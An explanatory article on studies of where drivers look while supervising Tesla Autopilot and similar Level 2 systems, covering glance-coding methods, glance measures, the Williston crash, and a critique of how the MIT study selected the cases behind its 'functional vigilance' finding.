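# Where drivers look when they supervise Tesla Autopilot and similar systems: on-road glance studies

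## What must the driver of a Level 2 car do, and why study it on real roads?

Level 2 driver assistance, also called partial automation, steers, brakes and accelerates for long stretches, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Since 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have used cameras in these cars to record where drivers look on public roads. Level 2 systems depend on the driver's attention, and these on-road glance studies are the most direct way to find out whether drivers are watching the road.

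### How car and driver share the work

A Level 2 system combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set, and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind slower traffic. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The numbering comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). In the accompanying chart, printed in SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2022), either function alone is Level 1, and both at once are Level 2. Lane keeping assistance is not on the scale, because it intervenes only briefly when the car is about to leave its lane.

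SAE assigns the level by the features in use at a given moment, so the same Tesla is at Level 2 with cruise control and automated steering both on, at Level 1 with cruise control alone, and at Level 0 when the driver does everything. When a study compares driving with and without a Level 2 system, the "without" driving can therefore include both Level 0 and Level 1. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study of new Autopilot users by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, counts both manual driving and driving with only cruise control on as "Autopilot off".

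The driver must do everything else, including spotting a cyclist, a stopped van or a truck turning across the road, judging whether the system is coping, and braking or steering if it isn't. The wording on SAE's chart is "You must constantly supervise these support features." A Level 3 feature alerts the driver to take over when it needs help. A Level 2 feature isn't guaranteed to do this, and the car may continue at full speed towards something its sensors have missed. SAE defines the levels by the roles that the design expects the driver and the system to play, so the driver's job stays the same even if they stop watching.

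Supervising is different from steering by hand. A driver who is steering watches the lane, corrects when the car drifts, and looks again. When the driver looks away, the corrections stop and the car begins to wander. In earlier work on everyday driving, cited in *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018), more time with the eyes off the road went together with more variation in lane position. With lane centring, the car follows its lane equally well whether the driver is looking at the road, a passenger or a phone, so the driver gets no sign that a look away has lasted too long until the rare moment when they need to intervene. Adaptive cruise control alone should have less of this effect, because the driver still has to watch the road to steer.

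### Autopilot then and now

In the years that researchers have studied most, Autopilot was a Level 2 system. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), has the clearest technical description. Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's adaptive cruise control, with Autosteer, its lane centring. Drivers could use the cruise control by itself, but could add Autosteer only when the cruise control was on and the car detected lane markings. In the owner's manual, Tesla wrote that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, with hands on the wheel at all times. But the software let drivers switch it on wherever the markings were good enough, and it checked for hands only by sensing torque, the small turning force that a hand puts on the wheel.

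MIT's recordings cover two generations of car. From 2016 on, owners drove their own Model S and Model X cars, which have an instrument panel behind the steering wheel. Later, volunteers borrowed 2020 Model 3s, which show speed, navigation, music and Autopilot's status on a single large touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard. A Model 3 driver checking whether Autopilot is on looks at the same place as one choosing a song, which makes glances hard to classify. The Model 3 also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it at the time. Its attention reminders, which warn drivers who seem not to be holding the wheel or watching the road, still depended on torque on the steering wheel. Tesla also kept changing the software over the air. Mueller and colleagues list twelve versions that ran in their cars in 2021 and 2022, so even a single study may cover several versions of Autopilot.

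Tesla's current product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more than Autopilot, but the driver's duties are the same. Tesla intended Autosteer for multi-lane roads with clear lane markings and FSD for any road, including city streets, where it attempts turns, intersections and roundabouts, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, an owner's manual from when Tesla offered both. FSD is still a Level 2 system, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla was promising an unsupervised version in customers' cars for the following year.

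Tesla's product names have changed in the past year. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). New buyers there get adaptive cruise control and pay $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, if they want the car to steer. Existing owners keep the features that came with their cars, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*. Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, thought the likely reason was pressure from California's motor vehicle department, which had objected to the name "Autopilot" as misleading. Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026 after a similar complaint from Germany's transport ministry, according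 to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. The US name is unchanged. MIT's Autopilot recordings are of the older and narrower product, and it would be rash to infer from them how people look around while FSD takes them through a city junction.

### Why attention might slip

Long before Autopilot existed, psychologists had evidence that people supervise automation poorly. The NTSB cites research going back to 1993 that people do badly at tasks requiring passive vigilance, which means waiting for something that hardly ever happens. Supervising is harder when the system is reliable, because each uneventful hour gives the driver more reason to trust it, and looking away is nearly always harmless. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, Guy Mangiamele, the director of a car-testing firm, says Tesla's present system may go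 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong, but at some point it will. If the first error came at 1,000 miles, a driver travelling at 65 mph would have to watch for more than fifteen hours to catch it. A driver who paid no attention for the first fourteen would come to no harm and could wrongly conclude that the system doesn't need watching. This is usually called automation complacency.

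It was an expectation, though, and one can argue the other way. A driver who no longer has to hold the lane might use the spare capacity to look further ahead or to check the mirrors. Researchers who work with MIT's data reported in SAE Update that drivers themselves start the vast majority of transfers of control from the system back to the driver, which suggests that they recognise situations the system handles badly. (They also reported that drivers choose higher speeds with the system on.)

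### The crash near Williston, Florida

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across a highway near Williston. The Tesla's driver died. It was the first known highway death in a vehicle under automated controls, according to Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a defect investigation covering 43,781 Model S and Model X cars and closed it in January 2017, according to its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) focused more on the driver.

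Autopilot had not been designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and it did not slow down. The driver did not brake or steer either, although the NTSB found that he had enough distance to see the truck and act. His last input, a change to the cruise speed, came 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time it sensed his hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in all, and once went nearly six minutes without sensing them. The car displayed a message to hold the wheel seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but the louder second chime never sounded. The driver did what the system required each time, yet he did not react to the truck. The NTSB concluded that he was inattentive but could not establish why, and nobody knows what he was looking at.

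The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by permitting this. It objected to the torque sensor because driving is a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It recommended that makers of Level 2 cars restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find more effective ways to sense whether the driver is engaged and to alert one who is not. Some makers have since turned to cameras. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify the restrictions, and to require manufacturers to report crashes together with the miles driven with the systems on.

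Tesla had by then changed its warnings. With the software in the crashed car, the first warning above 45 mph came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. At lower speeds there was no warning, except on some curves. With version 8, which Tesla released in September 2016, the first warning on suitable roads came after two minutes above 45 mph, or three minutes if the car was following another, and after ten minutes at lower speeds. After three warnings, Autosteer switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Two minutes is still long enough to travel more than two miles at 65 mph. By the time of the NTSB's report, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe had adopted a regulation, expected to take effect in early 2018, that required lane-keeping systems to give a first warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel.

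All these numbers are about hands. To choose a sensible limit, or to know whether hands are worth measuring, a regulator would want to know where drivers look in the meantime. The NTSB called long-running studies of everyday driving essential for this, and pointed to one under way at Virginia Tech and another by Volvo in Sweden.

### Five places to watch a driver

In a driving simulator, the researcher controls nearly everything. Cabrall and colleagues tested steering automation that switched on or off according to where people looked. They sat 31 people in front of a 24-inch monitor with a gaming wheel and had them change a CD at six fixed moments in each drive. Everyone faced the same road and the same distraction, and nobody could get hurt. But the simulated road had no other traffic, and participants who looked away risked only a poor score for lane keeping.

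On a test track, people drive a real car, and researchers can stage hazards that they could never arrange among other road users. Some drivers on closed tracks have ignored the system's warnings long enough to set off its last-resort measures, according to earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite. The weakness of track studies is that participants know somebody has planned the drive and cleared the road. In instructed on-road studies, everyone drives a set route in real traffic, which makes drivers easy to compare. But researchers also tell the drivers what to do and often ride with them, and most people drive well when someone else is in the car.

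In a field trial, researchers lend volunteers instrumented cars for everyday use over days or weeks. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a Model 3 for a month. Mueller's team calls this work naturalistic because the volunteers drove wherever they liked. A trial like this shows how habits form from the first day, but a month is short compared with years of ownership, and habits may keep changing after the car goes back.

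Strictly defined, a naturalistic study records people on their own trips, with no set route or task, and usually in their own cars. It comes closest to showing what drivers do on ordinary trips with a system they know. Its weakness is that the drivers choose when to turn the system on. SAE Update describes the typical conditions for Level 2 as free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, conditions in which people might look away more in any car. Analysts who compare driving with the system on and off therefore have to separate the effect of the system from the effect of easy driving conditions, which is not always possible.

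The case for studying supervision on real roads is still strong, because drivers are expected to supervise less carefully as they come to trust the system, and that trust takes more driving to develop than the simulator session of about half an hour allowed.

Cameras in the car let researchers time each look away from the road as well as add up the total. The total alone can mislead, because a driver who looks away for 12 seconds of every minute may take twelve one-second looks or three four-second looks, and at 65 mph a car covers about 380 feet in four seconds. Researchers therefore need to find out whether drivers take longer looks away when the car is steering, and whether they look away more often.

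## How are glances recorded, coded and summarised?

Many studies use ISO 15007 (*Road vehicles*, 2020; confirmed as current in 2026), the international standard for measuring drivers' visual behaviour, to define when a glance starts and ends and where the driver is looking. Drivers' eyes usually rest on one point for between a tenth of a second and two seconds (a fixation) and then jump to the next (a saccade). A glance consists of all the fixations and saccades within one area, such as a mirror or the centre screen. It starts when the eyes begin to move towards the area and ends when they move away, so the jump to a touchscreen counts as part of the glance at it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) point out in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a review of about 175 behavioural studies, that some researchers leave the jumps out, which makes each glance slightly shorter.

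### People labelling video

Nearly all large naturalistic studies use ordinary cameras, which are cheap, need little upkeep and don't get in the driver's way. An annotator later labels each frame of the driver's face, for example as "forward", "rear-view mirror" or "down". The cameras record between 10 and 30 frames a second. At 30 frames a second, the rate in the Model 3 trial by Mueller and colleagues, frames are 33 milliseconds apart. At 10 they are 100 milliseconds apart, and annotators miss many of the shortest glances, which biases the results towards longer ones.

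For *Comparing Three Methods of Eye-Glance Transition Coding* (2016), a report from the US National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, five trained analysts and one expert coded 90 video clips from a large naturalistic study. They used three rules for coding the moments when the eyes are moving between areas. Depending on the rule, a team should allow 10 to 14 minutes of work for each minute of video. The coders agreed about 88% of the time under every rule, and the rules gave similar glance durations and shares of time away from the forward view.

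*Does order matter?* (Lee, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) describes a stricter procedure that MIT's AgeLab used for an experiment on highways near Boston. Two people coded every video independently. A third stepped in if they disagreed about the number of glances or the target of a glance, or if their timings differed by more than 200 milliseconds. Mueller's team had thousands of clips to code, so it checked a sample. A second annotator reviewed 30% of the clips, chosen at random, and a senior member of the MIT team reviewed another 10%. Each of the remaining 60% was labelled by one person and checked only in a final search for gaps and inconsistencies.

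Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. To find out how often this happens, Jansen, van der Kint and Hermens (2020), in *Does agreement mean accuracy?*, filmed three drivers of different heights in a parked truck as they followed instructions to look at twenty known places. Ten people then judged from the video where each driver was looking. They were right well under half the time for most of the places, and they were not always right about the places on which they agreed strongly. They did better when the researchers merged neighbouring places into larger areas.

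Coding errors arise partly from the camera's position. The camera usually sits to one side, on the windscreen pillar or below the rear-view mirror, and people are worse at judging gaze direction from an angle, so they may mistake a glance at the speedometer for one at the steering wheel. The truck test was harder than ordinary coding in some ways, because the annotators had little experience and saw only the driver, not the traffic that might explain a glance. Its results are still a good reason to trust broad distinctions, such as road versus lap, more than fine ones, such as speedometer versus steering wheel.

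### Research eye trackers

An eye tracker measures the direction of gaze, so nobody has to judge it from the driver's face. The tracker is either worn on the head or uses cameras on the dashboard. Trackers commonly take 30 to 60 measurements a second, and some head-worn models reach 120. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that, in good conditions, head-worn trackers are accurate to within half a degree and dashboard trackers to within about one degree. One degree is about 1.2 centimetres at a distance of 70 centimetres, which is easily accurate enough to tell a mirror from the windscreen.

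Cars rarely provide good conditions for eye tracking. Accuracy falls in dim light and when the driver looks more than 15 degrees to one side, which many off-road glances require. Vibration and sudden changes of light also cause errors. Researchers usually calibrate the tracker once, before setting off, and few stop to recalibrate it. Head-worn trackers can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because drivers who aren't used to a frame or a cable may turn their heads less and move their eyes more.

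Few naturalistic studies use eye trackers, because of the cost. *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2020) draws on a Swedish project that did. Ten Volvos carried trackers that took 60 measurements a second and automatically classed each glance as on or off the forward path. This makes it possible to analyse months of driving, but two categories cannot separate a glance at a mirror from a glance at a phone. For automated analysis like this, ISO sets out a check on 5% of the data using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance.

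### Cameras built into the car

Some new cars have an eye tracker as standard equipment. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) used data from a stereo camera behind the steering wheel of Mercedes-Benz test cars. The camera detects the pupil and the reflection of a light, normally infrared, on the surface of the eye. Software works out the direction of gaze from their relative positions and assigns it to a glance area, so nobody had to label frames by hand. The cars sent their data over the air, which let the researchers collect 2,755 trips from more than 100 cars within three months.

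Outsiders can check less of this than of a hand-coded study. Ebel and colleagues report a true positive rate above 90% for the touchscreen, which means that when a driver is looking at it, the system registers this more than nine times in ten. That figure doesn't cover how often the system registers a look at the touchscreen when the driver is looking elsewhere. The system cannot store raw video, so nobody can check a suspicious glance against footage of the driver's face. Ebel and colleagues also don't give a sampling rate for gaze (the four readings a second in their paper are for speed and steering angle), so readers can't tell how precisely the camera times a glance.

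### Head pose and true gaze

Heads are much easier to track than pupils, so simpler systems infer a driver's gaze from an estimate of where their face is pointing. This works well when drivers turn their heads to look at something, but badly when they move only their eyes.

Lee, Muñoz and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating Drivers' Head and Glance Correspondence*, measured how accurately head rotation alone shows where a driver is looking. They trained several programs to guess the glance area from head rotation, using recordings of 22 people on a 15-mile route in Virginia. The best program distinguished glances at the road from glances at the centre stack (the column of controls in the middle of the dashboard) 83% of the time. Accuracy reached 90% for the right mirror, which is further from the road ahead.

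Those figures come from data in which the researchers had evened out the number of glances to each area. In the original recordings, about 95% of the glances to either the road or the centre stack were to the road, so a program that always answered "road" would have scored about 95% without detecting any glances away from it. One of the programs scored 93% on the original data, but its kappa was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A high accuracy figure for a driver-monitoring camera therefore means little unless the maker also reports how many off-road glances the camera detected.

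Drivers also differ in how they look around. *Owl and Lizard* (Fridman, Lee and colleagues, 2015) calls those who turn their heads "owls" and those who move mainly their eyes "lizards". The researchers took video of 40 drivers on an interstate highway that annotators had already labelled, and had a program sort the images into six glance areas. The program was right 89.2% of the time from the head alone and 94.6% of the time when it also used the position of the pupil. The gain was largest for the centre stack, at 8.7 percentage points. Pupil position helped a great deal with lizards but not at all with owls.

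Even the better figure covers only the images that the program was confident enough to classify. The program found both a face and a pupil in 61.6% of the images and gave an answer for 7.1% of those. It averaged 1.3 answers a second, too few to time a one-second look. Most of its mistakes were looks elsewhere that it classed as looks at the road, so it would have understated the time drivers spent looking away.

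Software has improved since then. In *Gaze Zone Classification for Driving Studies Using YOLOv8 Image Classification*, Hermens, Anker and Noten report near-perfect accuracy with nine to twelve glance areas, where researchers can tune the program to particular drivers and conditions. But programs like this usually learn from images that people have labelled, so they also learn any labelling mistakes.

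### Cleaning the record

The raw output of an eye tracker is full of breaks. A blink hides the pupil, a hand passes in front of the camera, or the eyes cross the instrument panel on their way to somewhere else. If researchers left these breaks in, one long look would appear as several short ones. Ebel and colleagues, following ISO 15007 and earlier research, applied these rules:

- If the tracker lost the eyes for less than 300 milliseconds and found them in the same area as before, they filled the gap.
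- They merged any glance shorter than 120 milliseconds into its surroundings. ISO treats such a brief stop as a "fly through", a snapshot of the eyes passing over an area on the way to another.
- They treated eyelid closures shorter than 500 milliseconds as blinks and filled them in too.

These rules can decide whether a glance counts as long. Suppose a driver looks at the touchscreen for 1.1 seconds, blinks for 0.25 seconds, and looks at it for another 0.9 seconds. The raw record has two glances, neither over 2 seconds. Cleaning merges them into one glance of 2.25 seconds, which counts as long. The merged glance is a fair description of what the driver did, but two studies that treat blinks differently would report different numbers of long glances from the same drive.

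Ebel and colleagues exclude eye closures from glance time only if they last 500 milliseconds or more, a length ISO links to microsleeps. ISO defines a normal blink as lasting up to 300 milliseconds and calls a closure of 300 to 500 milliseconds a "long closed duration". A tired driver's slow blink can therefore count as time spent looking at the touchscreen.

The researchers discarded any sequence of touchscreen use in which the tracker lost the driver's eyes for more than 300 milliseconds. They also dropped sequences in which a passenger was on board, the car was standing still, or the level of automation changed part-way through. This left 10,139 of 30,158 sequences. These exclusions make the comparison cleaner, but the results describe people driving alone with their eyes in clear view of the camera.

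### Five measures and how they move together

Researchers summarise the cleaned glances with a few related measures, including the average length of a look away from the road, the number of looks away per minute and the percentage of time spent looking away. Suppose a driver looks at the road for an average of 3.0 seconds at a time and away for 1.0 second. Each pair of looks takes 4 seconds, so the driver looks away 15 times a minute and spends 25% of the time looking away. If the average look away lengthens to 1.3 seconds and the average look at the road stays the same, each pair takes 4.3 seconds. The driver then looks away only about 14 times a minute but spends about 30% of the time looking away.

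| Measure | How to calculate it | Looks away of 1.0 s | Looks away of 1.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glance duration | total off-road time ÷ number of off-road glances | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Glance rate | number of off-road glances ÷ driving time | 15 a minute | 14 a minute |
| Total eyes-off-road time | sum of all off-road glances | 15 s per minute | 18 s per minute |
| Off-road share | total eyes-off-road time ÷ driving time | 25% | 30% |
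| Long-glance proportion | off-road glances over 2 s ÷ all off-road glances | about 5% | about 13% |

The off-road share is the glance rate multiplied by the mean glance duration, so it can rise while the rate falls. This driver still watches the road for 3 seconds between off-road glances but looks away for longer each time. The glance rate therefore falls, and reporting it alone would make the driver seem slightly more attentive. A lower rate indicates more attention to the road only if the glances have not grown longer.

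Total eyes-off-road time grows with the length of the recording, so it is most useful for a task with a clear start and finish. Tuning a radio to a given station, for example, took the drivers in *Does order matter?* about 13 glances at the centre stack. For ordinary driving, where one recording may be ten times as long as another, the share of time spent looking off the road is easier to compare. Some researchers instead report the share of time spent looking at the road centre or forward path.

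The last row of the table needs one more assumption, about how much the looks away vary around their average. Most are short and a few are very long. Morando and colleagues describe this with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. For drivers who were looking back and forth repeatedly, the spread of that curve, σ, was about 0.5. With a mean duration m, the proportion of glances over 2 seconds is the part of a standard bell curve that lies above

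z = (ln 2 − ln m + σ²/2) / σ

A 30% increase in mean glance duration, from 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, lowers z from 1.64 to 1.11 and raises the proportion of long glances from about 5% to about 13%. The starting point is realistic, since Lee and colleagues recorded radio-tuning glances that averaged 1.02 seconds, with 5% over 2 seconds. A study that reports a large rise in long glances may therefore have found the same change in behaviour as one that reports a modest rise in the mean.

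Studies also differ in how they define a long glance. Ebel and colleagues record whether each sequence of touches included a glance at the touchscreen of more than 2 seconds. A longer sequence, with more glances in it, has more chances to include one. Their figures are therefore not interchangeable with the proportion of all glances that last more than 2 seconds.

### Which areas count as road?

All of these measures depend on what counts as off-road, which is where studies differ most. ISO excludes the rear-view mirror from the "road scene ahead" but lets researchers adapt the definition if they state which areas they count as road. Mueller and colleagues count the mirrors and side windows as on-road, count looking down or over the shoulder as off-road, and code the Tesla's display separately. *Does order matter?* classes mirrors as off-road but driving-related. A 2017 crash study by Seppelt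 and colleagues, cited by Jansen and colleagues, counted mirrors, side windows and the instrument panel as off-road. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, eye-tracker studies often define the road as a circle around the point where the driver looks most, with a radius between 6 and 10 degrees. A look at a car two lanes away can fall outside that circle.

The choice of which glance areas count as off-road can have a large effect on the results. If a driver spends one minute looking ahead for 46 seconds, at the mirrors for 4, at the display for 6 and at a phone in their lap for 4, the off-road share is 7% by Mueller's definition. It is 17% if the display also counts as off-road, and 23% if the mirrors do too. Comparing off-road shares from two studies therefore requires checking their lists of glance areas first.

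Comparing glances with the system on and off within a single study is safer than comparing across studies, because the same definitions apply to both conditions. The comparison can still mislead if the system changes how often drivers check an area that studies classify differently. Autopilot gives a Model 3 driver a new reason to look at the display. Mueller and colleagues could not reliably separate those checks from other looks at the screen, so they coded them all as driving-related. This avoids counting supervision of the system as distraction, but it also counts looking at the screen to choose a song as driving-related.

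### What goes uncoded

Some glance data is lost or excluded before analysis. More than 12% of the studies that Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed reported problems recording gaze, and significant data losses ranged from 10% to 50%. In one study, glare and similar problems made over a quarter of the recordings unusable. Other researchers excluded every video in which the driver wore sunglasses.

Mueller and colleagues give unusually full figures on missing data. They cut their recordings into clips, each running from 10 seconds before an Autopilot attention reminder to 10 seconds after it ended. Of the 3,786 clips in which the car gave only its first reminder, a silent message on the display, 1,229 (32%) lacked complete glance data. Some were too dark to code, and in others the driver wore dark sunglasses. Hands were easier to code, with data missing from 704 of the same clips.

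Glance data was missing more often from clips of more serious events. It was missing from 42 of the 72 clips in which the reminders escalated (58%), and from 11 of the 16 in which the driver ignored them for so long that Autosteer was locked out for the rest of the trip (69%). One driver had 12 of those 16 lockouts, so a single person's sunglasses or night driving could account for much of the last figure. The researchers analysed only complete clips, and report that including the incomplete ones did not substantially change the patterns. This suggests that leaving out clips with a few unreadable seconds did not distort the results, but it can't show the same for clips in which the driver's eyes were never visible. If drivers behave differently at night or in strong sun, the recorded glances will not be typical of the missing ones.

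## What did the MIT study record, and did its first analysis find Autopilot drivers vigilant?

The MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) study has filmed Tesla owners on their everyday trips since 2016. Its first detailed analysis of Autopilot, released in 2019, covered 8,729 difficult situations around moments when Autopilot stopped controlling the car. The researchers found no case in which the driver reacted too late. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, cited the result as evidence that Autopilot drivers stay alert. The recordings are detailed enough to test that claim, but the analysis covered only moments when Autopilot disengaged, nearly always because the driver had taken over.

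### Owners' cars and lent cars

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes the study's design. By the time IEEE Access published the paper in 2019, the researchers had fitted 29 vehicles with recording equipment: 23 Tesla Model S and Model X cars, two Volvo S90s, two Range Rover Evoques and two Cadillac CT6s. The 122 drivers had covered 511,638 miles in 15,610 days of recording, about 33 miles a day. The paper gives no start date, but its example trip file is from July 2016.

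In the long-term part of the study, owners drove their own cars for more than a year. MIT recruited them through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth, and paid them for the time they spent on installation, maintenance and questionnaires. They had to accept cameras in the car and labels on the windows warning other people about the recording.

MIT also runs a field trial, in which volunteers borrow one of its cars for about four weeks and commute in it. Their commute must include certain highways, and they must pass a criminal-record check and a review of their driving record. Staff train each volunteer for about an hour and a half, partly by going through the driver assistance features one at a time, and then go with them on a highway drive of at least 30 minutes. The volunteers fill in questionnaires before and after the loan but not during it, to avoid interrupting normal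 use.

### What the recorder captures

A small computer in the trunk starts when the car does and records to a solid-state drive. Three or four webcams film the driver's face, the driver's body, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument panel. The computer also logs GPS position, acceleration and the messages on the car's internal network (the CAN bus), which carry vehicle data such as speed. Carmakers publish little about what these messages mean, so the researchers save them in raw form in case they learn to decode more of them later.

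Software then lines up all the streams at 30 frames a second, so an analyst can see the driver's face, the road and the state of the car at the same instant. In poor light the cameras may drop to 15 frames a second, and the software repeats frames to fill the gaps. The original frames are then twice as far apart, so the start and end times of night-time glances are less precise than they would be at a true 30 frames a second.

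The researchers discard some trips, for example if a camera was unplugged, the car never moved, or somebody who had not consented was driving. Participants can also ask MIT to delete particular trips, dates or times. This policy is hard to fault ethically, but a driver who did something foolish could have the recording deleted, and Fridman and colleagues don't report how often participants asked for deletions.

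The full collection came to 7.1 billion video frames, including 2.2 billion of drivers' faces by the paper's count. At 30 frames a second, that is about 20,000 hours of face video. Labelling every glance by hand would take one person more than 100 working years. Fridman and colleagues therefore planned to have neural networks estimate glance area, body position and the layout of the road scene, while people labelled training examples and reviewed selected material. Earlier naturalistic studies had concentrated on the seconds around crashes and near-crashes and left most of the driving unexamined, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

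### Who pays, and how big the study is now

A consortium of companies and other organisations, which MIT launched in 2015, funds the study, according to MIT's *Building an understanding of how drivers interact with emerging vehicle technologies* (2024). Fridman and colleagues list carmakers, parts suppliers, insurers and technology companies among the groups with an interest in the data, and full members may use it for their own internal purposes. Toyota's safety research centre is a continuing supporter, and the company has used the findings to design its own systems, according to MIT (2025). The published papers carry a statement that the views are the authors' own and that the members have not endorsed them. Members still have a commercial interest in the subject, and the public sees only part of the work. At the consortium's tenth anniversary, its founder, Bryan Reimer, spoke of having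 "published select outcomes", according to MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology*.

By then the consortium had more than 25 members and hundreds of terabytes of data. An up-to-date count of drivers and miles is harder to find. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026), which compares the available datasets, still lists the MIT study at 122 participants and 511,000 miles. Those totals date from 2019 and leave out later work, such as the trial with lent Model 3s. Lex Fridman, who led the study in its early years, is no longer actively involved, but he says in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, a web page about the project, that data collection continues.

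### Judging 18,928 disengagements

In May 2018, *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018) reported early results from 34 owners who shared 22 Teslas. They used Autopilot for 36% of their miles, though some never turned it on. The car started only 0.5% of nearly 20,000 disengagements, or about 100, which della Cava took as a sign that the group was not abusing the system. This is weak evidence about attention, because a driver could satisfy Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor without watching the road, as the Williston crash showed.

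The full analysis, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Fridman and other MIT researchers, examined whether drivers showed "functional vigilance". Edward Niedermeyer quotes the definition in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. A functionally vigilant driver detects critical signals (signs that they need to act) and chooses sensibly when to let Autopilot drive and when to take over. The definition sets no minimum share of time for looking at the road.

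The researchers reviewed 18,928 disengagements in the recordings. From the video, annotators classed 8,729 of them (46%) as "tricky situations", meaning challenging scenarios that could in theory have ended in a crash. Several people then judged when the critical signal appeared and whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time, continuing until they agreed.

Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives the breakdown, using a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations:

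| Driver's response | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory (acted before the situation developed) | 90.6% | 7,866 |
| Rapid or timely | 4.5% | 391 |
| Slow, or signal missed | 0% | 0 |
| Other | 4.9% | 425 |

The cars had travelled 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. Drivers therefore met a tricky situation at least once every 13 Autopilot miles and, by this count, handled every one. The researchers concluded that drivers used Autopilot a great deal and did not appear to trust it so much that they supervised it less well.

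The finding was a surprise. *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, an episode of Autonocast, the podcast Niedermeyer co-hosts, said it "bucks all the existing research" on people monitoring automation. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* describes, for instance, how NASA had found that pilots struggled to follow what highly automated cockpits were doing.

According to Rei's summary, the MIT researchers offered two explanations: drivers learn through use where Autopilot struggles, and tricky situations come up often enough to stop them trusting it too much. A man who said he was in the study commented under Rei's post that he had learned his car coped badly when coming over the crest of a hill, and that he watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

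If the researchers are right, the result depends on Autopilot being fairly bad. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had even the second generation of Autopilot hardware, and much of the driving was on old software. A driver who has to step in every 13 miles gets frequent practice and reminders. Guy Mangiamele estimates that Tesla's present system makes errors far less often, so errors would now do much less to keep drivers alert than they were supposed to do for the 2019 drivers.

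### Missed hazards that leave no trace

The search began with disengagements, which means that a situation entered the analysis only if Autopilot stopped controlling the car. Whether the annotators could see a lapse of attention depended on how it ended:

| What happened in a difficult situation | Disengagement? | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver saw it coming and took over | Yes | Yes, as anticipatory |
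| The driver noticed late and grabbed the wheel | Yes | Yes, as slow |
| The driver was looking away, and Autopilot or another road user avoided trouble | No | No |
| The driver was watching and rightly left Autopilot on | No | No |

The absence of late grabs at the wheel is some evidence that drivers were vigilant. If they had often missed situations that needed a response, some of them should have reacted late, and the annotators would have seen it. But these data can't show how often drivers missed something. Their success rate is the number of situations they caught divided by the number they caught plus the number they missed, and the analysis has no count of misses. The published table would look the same whether drivers missed nothing, for a success rate of 100%, or missed 970 situations, one every 116 Autopilot miles, for a success rate of 90%.

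If the truck in the Williston crash had cleared the highway a few seconds earlier, the Tesla would have driven on with Autopilot engaged and an inattentive driver behind the wheel. There would have been no disengagement and no clip to judge.

For a better test, researchers could use the forward camera to find difficult situations, whether or not the driver took over, and then check the face camera. The MIT recordings contain both views for whole trips, so researchers could correct the way this analysis picked its cases without collecting new data.

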